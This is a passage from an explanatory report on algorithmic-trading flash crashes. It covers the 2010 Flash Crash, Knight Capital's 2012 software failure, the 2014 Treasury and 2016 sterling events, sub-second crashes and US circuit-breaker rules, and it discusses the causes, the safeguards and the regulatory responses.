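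An article in LSE Business Review instead stresses that HFTs are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers. HFTs bought before prices rose and sold before prices fell. From 3 to 5 May, they made about 34% of all purchases that filled waiting sell offers, but nearly 58% of such purchases in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. A firm that makes money this way has little reason to buy during a collapse. The 2011 draft estimates that HFTs did even better than usual on 6 May, while slower intermediaries suffered significant losses.

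### Navinder Sarao's spoofing

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the US Department of Justice. He traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The indictment contained 22 counts: ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing, which is placing orders that the trader means to cancel. He pleaded guilty to the wire fraud and spoofing counts in November 2016.

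According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), his main program typically placed five large sell orders at successive prices, the nearest at least two price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved all five orders with it, usually within half a second, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade.

On 6 May 2010 he switched the program on about 14 times and generated about 85 of these orders. While the program was running, the orders made up on average more than 20% of the sell side of the order book. He also spoofed by hand, placing orders for the maximum of 2,000 contracts and cancelling most of them within two seconds.

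Navinder Singh Sarao admitted to at least $12.87 million in unlawful gains between 2009 and 2014, and his sentence required him to forfeit that money. In a parallel civil case, the CFTC (2016) asked a court to approve more than $38 million in monetary sanctions and a permanent trading ban. The court entered a consent order on 17 November 2016, according to the National Law Review's *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*.

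None of this shows how much of the crash he caused. The spoofing count he pleaded guilty to concerns orders he placed on 10 March 2014, although the facts he admitted include his trading on 6 May 2010. Those facts show that he wanted to push prices down, but not by how much, since a spoofer can profit from a very small movement.

A rough calculation suggests that Sarao's program usually had only a small effect on the price. It made him at least $9.67 million over 3,653 activations, or about $2,650 each time. One price step in the E-mini is worth $12.50 a contract, so a trader with 200 contracts would make almost that much from a single step. The price fell more than 200 steps on 6 May. He had also used the program on 4 and 5 May, and nothing similar happened on those days.

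Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the alleged mechanism. They confirmed that sell orders far outweighed buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, which fits the way Sarao traded. They measured whether imbalances at such prices normally predict later price movements and found little or no relationship. Any effect they did find was "minuscule". They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

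Experts working for the government had reached the opposite conclusion about such imbalances. The academics' draft also predates Sarao's guilty plea, in which he admitted that his orders had moved prices on thousands of occasions. The two positions are closer than they seem, since both allow for small effects. The academics say they can't rule out a larger effect if some programs were watching for imbalances deep in the order book and their owners left the market as a result. On this evidence Sarao was probably a minor contributor, but no one has produced a convincing estimate of his share.

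### Arbitrage between fragmented markets

Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the fund's sales met so few buyers, though US markets as a whole had many, because the arbitrage that normally connects those markets weakened while the fund was selling.

Suppose the E-mini's order book contains bids for 1,000 contracts near the current price, and the books for SPY and the underlying shares contain bids equivalent to another 3,000. A seller of 2,000 contracts should have no trouble. As the E-mini's price slips, arbitrageurs buy there and sell in the other markets, so the seller in effect reaches all 4,000 bids. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller uses up the 1,000 E-mini bids and still has 1,000 contracts to sell, so the price collapses even though no one has cancelled bids in the other markets.

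If arbitrage was failing, prices for the same thing should have drifted apart before they collapsed. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that they did. Seconds before the crash, price gaps between trading venues became abnormally large for the E-mini and SPY, and for the 31 S&P 500 shares that fell most. The paper's example is 3M, whose price on the BATS exchange departed from its price elsewhere right before the plunge. 3M also fell too early for Donohue's account of uncoordinated exchanges to explain.

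The gap between the E-mini and SPY widened further during the recovery. At its widest, the lowest offer for the E-mini was more than 1% below the highest bid for SPY, Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. An arbitrageur could in principle have made over $500 per contract. The fund sold most of its contracts in these minutes, and the researchers estimate that the poor prices cost it $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale. Yueshen calls the fund a victim of the crash.

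This explanation seems to contradict the joint report, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from Chicago to New York. Both can be right if they describe different minutes of the crash. SPY fell with the E-mini at first, so arbitrage must have been working, and it may have weakened shortly before the steepest drop. It can't have disappeared completely, because in the 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, a mixed group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs added about 70,000 contracts to its holdings during the fall and recovery.

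It is less certain whether the price gaps between venues caused the crash. When prices move violently, they will differ between venues simply because some venues update sooner, so the gaps may have been an early symptom of the crash. In the published article, *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen claim only "suggestive evidence".

Faulty data could have been one reason arbitrage weakened. Aldrich and his co-authors found that public reports of SPY trades began to arrive later and later at about the time the crash started. An arbitrageur who relied on them would have been comparing a live futures price with an old share price. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second halt in the E-mini, so the late markings, rather than the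 halt, may have prompted the recovery. The researchers call these observations about the delays preliminary and tenuous, and heavy trading may simply have slowed the reporting.

### One-sided trading as a warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of trouble earlier in the day. Their measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each. If sellers initiated the trades for 7,000 contracts in a block of 10,000 and buyers initiated the trades for the other 3,000, the imbalance is 4,000 contracts, or 40%. VPIN is the average of this percentage over recent blocks.

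A high value of the measure is a danger sign for market makers, because one-sided selling may come from people who know more than they do. Researchers call such trading "toxic". According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of the work, the measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash.

A warning that lasts for hours is of limited use unless we know how often it occurs without a crash following. Investors were selling throughout the day of the 2010 crash because of bad news from Europe, and we would expect unbalanced trading on any such day. On 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress, the E-mini's exchange handled a record number of messages, and prices followed a similar path except for the sudden collapse and rebound. A useful warning would have to distinguish the afternoon of the crash from that one.

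The price gaps that Menkveld and Yueshen found appeared closer to the crash, but perhaps too close to be a useful warning. Yueshen hopes for a warning three to ten minutes ahead, which would give a person time to act. Menkveld describes gaps that appeared only seconds before prices fell. A program could stop trading in that time, but many firms pausing at once was already part of the problem in the share market on 6 May.

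### Whether removing one actor would have prevented the crash

| If the main cause was | Did anyone choose the crash? | Would removing one actor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | No. The fund wanted a hedge. | Probably, on that afternoon |
| High-frequency traders | No. They followed their usual strategies. | No. Fifteen similar accounts would have remained. |
| Sarao's spoofing | He chose to push prices down, but not to cause a collapse. | Yes, if his orders were decisive, which is unlikely |
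| Broken arbitrage | No | No, unless a single technical fault broke it |
| One-sided selling | No. Many investors were reacting to the news. | Only if one seller made up much of the imbalance, as the fund may have done |

In none of these explanations did a principal want the crash, so it is safe to say that no one chose it, in the weak sense that no one wanted it. Aldrich and his co-authors say that even Sarao, the only proven wrongdoer, could not have foreseen the crash, whether or not his orders were necessary for it.

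The strong reading, that no single principal's error or scheme explains the collapse, is harder to defend. The best-supported explanation is that the fund's program was selling in a market short of buyers, under which the crash probably would not have happened at 2:45 p.m. without the fund. An engineer could also have seen from the program alone that it had no minimum price.

But the fund's program was not enough by itself to cause the crash. If HFTs had been willing to hold 30,000 contracts instead of 4,000, or if arbitrage had kept working, the same sale might have caused only an ordinary decline. Several conditions may each have been necessary. The fund made the most obvious mistake, but the crash was partly emergent, because the size of the damage depended on how everyone else's programs responded.

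Aldrich and his co-authors also consider whether the market had reached a critical state in which any of millions of actions could have set off the collapse. If so, another seller would have started the crash had the fund not been there. Data from one afternoon can't establish this, but similar crashes in other markets would make it more plausible if they happened without a comparable seller.

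## Knight Capital, 2012: one firm's faulty program

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage firm Knight Capital traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash, but examining one firm's computers was enough to find the cause of Knight's losses. Knight's malfunction can therefore be studied separately from the reactions of other firms' programs.

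The details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight traded for itself and its customers, and accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so its customers could take part.

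The failure had four ingredients, some of them years old:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a routine called Power Peg but left it on the router's servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the routine afterwards.
- In 2012 Knight's new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old routine, so that the flag would activate only the new code.
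- From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The function that Knight moved in 2005 counted the shares traded for a customer's order, so that the router would stop when the order was filled. If a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 200 at a time, it should stop after five of them have traded. Without the counter, the router keeps buying 200 shares at a time until someone turns it off.

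When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. On average, each of the 212 orders led to almost 19,000 trades.

The excess purchases left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, and the excess sales left it owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm trading on that scale buys at rising prices and sells at falling ones. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of the positions.

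Other traders' reactions may have changed how far prices moved, and so how much Knight lost. But the router would have sent the same unwanted orders even in a calm market, and it would have sent none if the technician had copied the code to the eighth server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

None of the four factors would have done any damage alone. The Flash Crash may likewise have required several conditions at once. But Knight owned all the code and servers involved, so it could have tested them together, whereas the fund that sold E-minis in 2010 could not test its program against everyone else's.

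The SEC's order describes sharp price moves in dozens of stocks, but no fall in the market as a whole. One likely reason is that Knight was buying almost as much as it was selling. In 2010, the fund was only selling, and arbitrageurs passed its sales on to other markets.

### What Knight's staff knew

The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff. It sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The missed server had caused these errors too, while processing orders for pre-market trading. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

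Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order. Staff could see that something was wrong, but because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell which program was responsible.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working correctly. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, since the trouble had begun the day it came into use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

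Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders without anyone having to understand them. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to do this, and the SEC concluded that it needed one. Staff may have been reluctant because disconnecting would also have held up customers' orders. Waiting for a diagnosis cost much more than disconnecting would have, since the eventual loss averaged more than $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected.

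The fund's staff in 2010 had about 13 minutes before the E-mini reached its low, while Knight's staff had 45 minutes plus the warnings before the open. Knight's staff had time to intervene, but they didn't understand the fault and had no rule that would have let them act without understanding it. The software's speed still mattered because, at roughly 1,500 trades a second, it did a great deal of damage in every minute they were uncertain.

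Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival trading firm, helped rescue the company and merged with it in 2013.

### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a regulation meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, on 3 November 2010. It had proposed the rule that January, before the Flash Crash, mainly because it was concerned about brokers who let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity. Some of these brokers applied no checks to the orders, a practice called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which announced the final rule, cites a report that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading.

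The same document gives a hypothetical example in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check made after each trade would only have shown the broker how large the problem was, so the rule requires checks before an order reaches the market.

Under the rule, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take it or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

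Knight had several safeguards on 1 August 2012, and the SEC explained why each of them failed.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The customers' orders were sound. The error arose in the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this type. |
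| A $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Nothing connected the limit to the system that sent orders. |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. |

Of Knight's safeguards, the limit on the 33 Account came closest to preventing the loss. The account collected trades that Knight's systems could not match to customers' orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on it, but the limit could not block orders. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a limit that could block orders would probably have done so within seconds. It might also have blocked sound orders on other days, since the account had other uses, but that would have cost far less.

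Knight's reviews were too narrow to catch the problem. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. In his certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he did not notice.

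Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule already required limits that would have contained the damage, but it relied on each firm to work out where its own systems could fail, and Knight had not done that.

### Kill switches at the exchanges

If a firm can't stop its own program, the exchange receiving the orders can refuse them. A kill switch to do this was a main proposal at an SEC meeting with the industry in October 2012, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading knightmares*. In September 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that exchanges and other market bodies would propose rules for kill switches. The immediate reason was an interruption of trading in Nasdaq-listed shares the month before.

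Nasdaq's version, described in an SEC notice (2014), began in March 2014. A trading firm sets a daily limit on its net exposure for each identifier it uses to send orders. The exchange e-mails the firm when its completed trades reach 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. If the trades exceed the limit, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders under that identifier, except some auction orders, and accepts no new ones. To resume, the firm must explain what happened and why it is safe to let it trade again.

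This design deals with two of Knight's problems, because the switch works even if nobody reads the e-mails and stops the orders before anyone has found the fault. But it is optional, and the firm chooses the limit. It also counts only trades on Nasdaq, so a faulty router that spreads its orders over several exchanges could do a lot of damage before it reached the limit on any one exchange.

A net limit that subtracts sales of one company's shares from purchases of another's would have counted only about $350 million of Knight's $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, because its purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. NYSE later offered a gross limit, which the SEC describes as counting purchases and sales across all shares as positive amounts. But a firm that handles a tenth of US share trading reaches a large gross total every ordinary day, so it has to set a gross limit high.

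An NYSE guide (2025) lists controls that fit Knight's failure more closely, including limits on duplicate orders and on how fast a firm can send orders. Nearly all of them are still optional. NYSE tells firms to use them in addition to their own controls, and accepts no responsibility for how firms set them.

### What a firm's own controls cannot see

A broker can compare its orders with its customers' instructions, its capital and its normal behaviour. A well-placed control can catch a mismatch like the one at Knight, but an emergent outcome can occur without a mismatch at any firm.

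Suppose 20 firms each have a daily limit of $100 million on net sales, and bad news leads each of them to sell $60 million of the same shares within ten minutes. Every firm is well within its limit, and a switch like Nasdaq's would only send each one an e-mail when it reached 50%. Together, though, the firms are selling $1.2 billion of the shares. A limit of $50 million would block some of that selling, but it would also block a harmless $60 million sale by one firm on a day when the other 19 were doing nothing. The right limit for each firm depends on what the others are about to do, which it doesn't know.

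The Market Access Rule covers securities, so it would not have applied to the E-mini, a futures contract. Even a similar rule for futures would probably have let the fund's program run in 2010. The program sent small orders that added up to what the fund meant to sell. A broker could have objected that the program set no minimum price, but that would have meant second-guessing a customer's deliberate choice. The high-frequency traders would have passed the rule's checks easily, because their holdings stayed small.

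A control that screens incoming orders also can't replace bids that firms withdraw, as they did in 2010. An exchange can see more than any single firm, but Nasdaq's switch compares each identifier only with its own limit. Detecting a problem across firms requires a different measure, such as the market price, which market-wide halts use.

Firm-level switches could make a shortage of buyers worse. When Nasdaq's switch stops a firm, it cancels the firm's bids as well as its offers to sell. This does little harm if one firm has a fault and the rest of the market is healthy. But if heavy trading pushes many firms past their limits at once, the switches would remove bids from the order book when sellers most need them, much as the firms' own pauses did on 6 May 2010.

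## Treasuries in 2014, sterling in 2016 and sub-second crashes in shares

Knight's losses came from its own code, and the 2010 crash probably would not have happened without a single fund's sale. Neither case shows whether prices can collapse without a broken program or an unusually large order. Official investigators found no single explanation for the sharp move in US government bonds in 2014 or for the one in the British pound in 2016.

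### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

A Treasury security is a loan to the US government that investors can resell. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it falls when the price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The table shows the yield on the ten-year Treasury note on 15 October 2014. The figures come from *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and staff of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

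| Time (Eastern) | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| Previous day's close | 2.20% |
| 9:33:19 a.m. | 2.02% |
| 9:39:39 a.m. | 1.86% |
| 9:44:35 a.m. | 1.99% |
| Close | 2.14% |

A fall of 16 basis points in yield raises the price of a ten-year note by roughly 1.4%. That is small compared with the 2010 crash, but Treasuries rarely move so far without news. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

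The only notable news that morning was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales at 8:30. Judging by earlier reactions to such reports, the yield should have dropped by about two basis points. It dropped by 11 in 25 minutes, possibly because many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were already closing those bets at a loss. But this drop came an hour before the 12 minutes in the table, which began at 9:33, and investigators found no news at that time.

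This was the reverse of a crash, as the price shot up because there were too few offers to sell. As in 2010, liquidity was low despite heavy trading. The depth of the order book was about 20% of its average for that time of day, while traders exchanged six to ten times the usual volume.

Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by program, did more than half of the trading that day, about the same as on the days used for comparison. Their share of trading in the ten-year note rose to 73.5% while the price was climbing and was 62.3% while it fell back. The firms left fewer orders in the book than usual but kept their bids and offers close together. Banks moved their bids and offers further apart and at times offered almost nothing for sale.

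As a group, the automated firms ended the 12 minutes with nearly the same holdings as they had started with, but their programs behaved differently. Some were selling to anyone who wanted to buy, while others were pushing the price up. Staff looked at individual algorithms to test whether the aggressive buyers were acting as market makers, which may buy back securities to limit their risk, rather than to bet on the price, when they have sold too much as it rises. This mostly didn't explain the buying, because the aggressive purchases during the rise mainly increased positions that the buyers already had.

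Some of these programs belonged to the same firm. In a self-trade, one firm is both buyer and seller, as when one of its programs accepts an offer from another. Self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year note during the rise, compared with an average of 5.6% on the comparison days. They also accounted for nearly a fifth of net aggressive buying, so part of the apparent demand came from firms buying from themselves. Other traders' programs could not have distinguished these trades from trades between separate firms. The staff could not say whether the self-trading affected the price, and made no finding on whether any of it was unlawful.

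They found no order large enough to explain the event. A purchase of 3,000 ten-year futures contracts at 9:33:45 and another of 2,100 at 9:34:07 were together worth about $510 million. Orders of that size were common, and neither moved the price much, but they used up offers that sellers did not fully replace. A few firms also cancelled so many orders far from the current price that the futures exchange took longer to process everyone else's orders, which may have changed how some programs traded.

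The price reversed without a trading halt. In Treasury futures, as in the E-mini, traders could see only the ten best price levels. At about 9:39 the price had risen far enough to bring some large offers to sell into view, mainly in futures on the 30-year bond. The price never reached most of these offers, so the sight of them may have been enough to reverse it.

The Treasury event fits the strong reading of "no one chose it" better than the 2010 crash does, because investigators who could see which firms had traded found no one whose error or scheme explained it. But they lacked records of trades between banks and their customers, and of trades in options and interest-rate swaps, so they may have missed an important buyer. Tracing step by step how the programs produced the event would be stronger evidence of an emergent outcome than failing to find a culprit, but nobody has done this for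 the 12 minutes after 9:33.

### The pound just after midnight

On 7 October 2016 the pound lost almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. It was shortly after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling, and holidays in China and elsewhere had further reduced trading in Asia. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, reconstructed the fall in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), using records from a major currency-trading platform and from CME, the exchange company that also runs the E-mini.

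| London time | Pound on the currency platform | Sterling futures at CME |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.2600 | Trading |
| 00:07:11 | $1.2494 | Trading |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | Exchange pauses trading for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20 | At the daily lower limit of $1.2217 since 00:07:29 |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491 | At the limit |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | $1.20 to $1.22 | At the limit |
| 00:09:29 | Still volatile | Exchange halts trading for two minutes |
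| About 00:20 | About $1.23 | Trading, after one more ten-second pause |

During the first eight seconds, traders exchanged £252 million for dollars on the platform, nearly all of it by selling to buyers whose bids were already posted. The market absorbed these sales, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer barely changed until 00:07:14. The disorder began around $1.24, and by the time the pound reached $1.20, several platforms had moments with no bids.

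Early commentators blamed an article on the *Financial Times* website about the French president's demand for tough Brexit talks. The article appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the fall had begun, and repeated remarks that other outlets had already reported. Traders also suggested a typing error or deliberate manipulation. BIS found little or no hard evidence for either, but could not rule them out because its records were anonymous and incomplete.

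The best-supported explanation is hedging by banks that had sold options. Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell pounds at $1.25. The bank loses money as the pound falls below that price, so it sells pounds to offset the loss. The further the pound falls, the more the bank has to sell, and some banks leave this to a program that sells regardless of how many buyers there are. This resembles a chain of stop-loss orders, except that the selling comes from many banks, each limiting its own losses.

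UK supervisors collected data from 12 of the most active dealers. Hedging and customers' orders could have required them to sell up to £3.5 billion as the pound fell from its highest to its lowest price. By comparison, only a little over £2 billion changed hands in ten minutes on the two venues that BIS studied. Nobody knows how much of the £3.5 billion the dealers actually sold. But the potential selling was heaviest at about $1.24, where the disorder began, and levelled off near the lowest prices, which is consistent with the dealers' selling having contributed to the fall.

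Firms that normally bought and sold sterling all day withdrew, as share traders had in 2010. They stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's permission to restart. Some of the people on duty had little experience of trading sterling. Many firms later told BIS they were content to have stayed out, even though they could have profited by buying at the lowest prices. BIS warns that if firms pull out even sooner next time, each may be safer while the market as a whole becomes more fragile.

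### What a halt in one market does to its neighbours

CME paused sterling futures at 00:07:15, but the pound kept trading elsewhere and lost another nine cents in the next 26 seconds. The pause may have contributed to that fall, because some currency traders used the futures market for prices and hedging.

Suppose a market maker buys £5 million at $1.2390 and immediately sells the same amount in futures at $1.2400. It earns a tenth of a cent per pound, or $5,000, and later moves in the pound don't affect that profit. If the futures market is closed, it has to keep the pounds until it finds another buyer. If the price drops to $1.2000 in the meantime, as it did within 19 seconds of the pause, the firm loses $195,000. A sensible firm would therefore bid much less for the pounds or stop bidding, even though its own program and finances haven't changed.

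After the pause ended, the futures price soon reached its daily lower limit of $1.2217, and no one could trade below it. When the pound touched $1.1491 on the currency platform, the futures price was still more than seven cents higher. The two prices normally move together, so a program that relied on the futures price would have used a figure about 6% too high.

BIS concluded that the halts "may have further amplified" the trouble in the currency market, but it could not separate the effect of the first halt from that of the price fall that triggered it. A firm that withdrew at 00:07:15 might have been reacting to the two-cent drop rather than to the halt.

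The evidence from the recovery is mixed. According to Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, the order book began to fill again at around 00:09:30, one second after the futures exchange began a two-minute halt. Traders were therefore able to return without the futures price, but the pound reached its lowest price against the euro about 20 seconds into the halt.

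| Event | Did the exchange halt futures? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, 2010 | Yes, for five seconds | The E-mini and SPY recovered at once, but many single shares kept falling. |
| Treasuries, 2014 | No | Prices turned after about six minutes. |
| Sterling, 2016 | Yes, several times | The pound fell for another 26 seconds, then partly recovered. |

This comparison weakens the case that the 2010 pause caused most of the recovery, since Treasury prices reversed without a pause. It also suggests that a halt's effect depends on which market is halted. CME normally handled only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading, so pausing it left most of the market open. BIS counted some 60 or 70 currency trading platforms, which were not required to have circuit breakers, and nobody had the authority to stop them all.

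### Crashes that last less than a second

BIS lists five other sudden currency moves between 2011 and January 2016, including a 10% fall in the New Zealand dollar in two minutes and an 8% fall in the South African rand in ten. The Swiss franc jumped 41% in January 2015 because the Swiss central bank had just stopped capping its value against the euro. Most of the others had no comparable explanation. The list shows that 2010 was not unique, but because its events were selected, it can't show how often they occur.

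Researchers have counted much smaller events. Many use a definition from the market-data company Nanex, under which a share's price must move more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, within 1.5 seconds. A $50 share would have to rise or fall by more than 40 cents.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argue that such events reveal a new kind of market behaviour. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. Crashes became frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds, and spikes below about 950. The researchers interpret this as an abrupt transition from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

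A person who clicks once to sell 1,000 shares into a nearly empty order book can start a crash that is too fast for anyone to stop. The fact that a crash lasted half a second is therefore not proof that fast programs caused it by reacting to one another.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, lean towards this simpler explanation. They cite their group's earlier study of 2007 and 2008, in which 60% of the events were each triggered by a single market order. In their own data, the largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer widened before an event began. Most events occurred just after the market opened or closed, when order books are thin. The researchers suggest that traders cancel waiting orders, leaving gaps in the order book, and that the next market order then executes at a price far from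 the last one. People and programs can both do this. The data did not include the full order book, so the researchers could not observe the cancellations directly.

### Whether high-frequency traders help or harm

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found little evidence that high-frequency traders (HFTs) caused sudden price moves. On average, HFTs softened the moves by buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. But this held only when a single share moved. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied.

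A likely reason is that firms can hold only limited positions, as was true of the 16 HFT accounts in the E-mini in 2010. Suppose a firm will hold at most $10 million of shares. It can buy $1 million of one falling share, but if 30 fall together, buying $1 million of each would take $30 million. The firm reaches its limit after ten and may then have to sell.

These findings are compatible with those of Johnson and colleagues, who counted events by duration, a method that does not show who was trading. A half-second crash may be too fast for people to intervene in even while some programs are making it milder. Brogaard and colleagues also measured something different, the largest 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals, and a firm can change direction within ten seconds. Suppose an HFT sells 3,000 shares in the first half-second of a fall and buys 5,000 in the remaining nine and a half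 seconds. It has bought 2,000 shares net over the interval and counts as a supplier of liquidity, even though its selling made the crash worse in the first half-second.

Studies of shorter events suggest the same. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders (HFTs) significantly worsened extreme falls lasting 1.5 seconds, while other traders helped prices recover. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) likewise found no sign that HFTs set off the fastest shocks, but found that they added to the imbalance once a shock was under way. The researchers also showed that the results depend heavily on how a study identifies its events, and urged regulators not to draw hasty conclusions.

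HFTs may not be the main group to watch. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, studied small flash crashes and rallies in the shares of 350 large and medium-sized British companies between January 2014 and June 2015. On average, "hybrid" firms drove the price. These firms trade mainly on behalf of clients, some with technology like that of HFTs. Their clients are principals who leave the timing of their trades to a program, as the fund did with its sales in 2010.

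### How often it happens

Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014, or about five per share, and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on a single day, 28 January, including 444 in the shares of American Airlines. Short sellers were rushing to buy back shares as prices rose, which pushed prices up further. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, still 84% higher than in 2014.

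Two years are too few to establish a trend, and only 81 of the shares were counted in both. The counts also end before trading agents built on language models became common, so they do not measure whether such agents have made these events more or less frequent. Researchers could use them as a baseline for later years.

Most of these events also differ from the 2010 crash in that the price at first stays where the event left it, though in a few cases it returns to its starting level after a single trade. It is usually clear within 50 to 100 trades whether the price will recover.

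The years that Johnson and colleagues studied contain more than 18,000 small events and only one Flash Crash, so a sudden fall in one share is almost useless as a warning of a wider collapse. A better warning might be many shares moving sharply at once, because that is when, according to Brogaard and colleagues, HFTs stop absorbing other traders' orders and start adding to them.

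## Circuit breakers adopted after 2010 and how they have worked

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when an index falls past a set threshold, so it responds to many shares dropping together. The US had one long before the Flash Crash, but it did not halt trading on 6 May 2010. Regulators and exchanges later lowered its thresholds and added separate limits for individual shares.

### Why the old rules did not stop trading

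US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones average lost 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force had argued that badly stressed markets shut down anyway, so planning halts in advance was better than leaving them to "chaos and system failure".

This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group consisted of exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, so it was judging rules that its members had written. Large trading and investment firms advised it.

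| Rules of | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%): one hour | 400 points (19%): two hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): one hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to one hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

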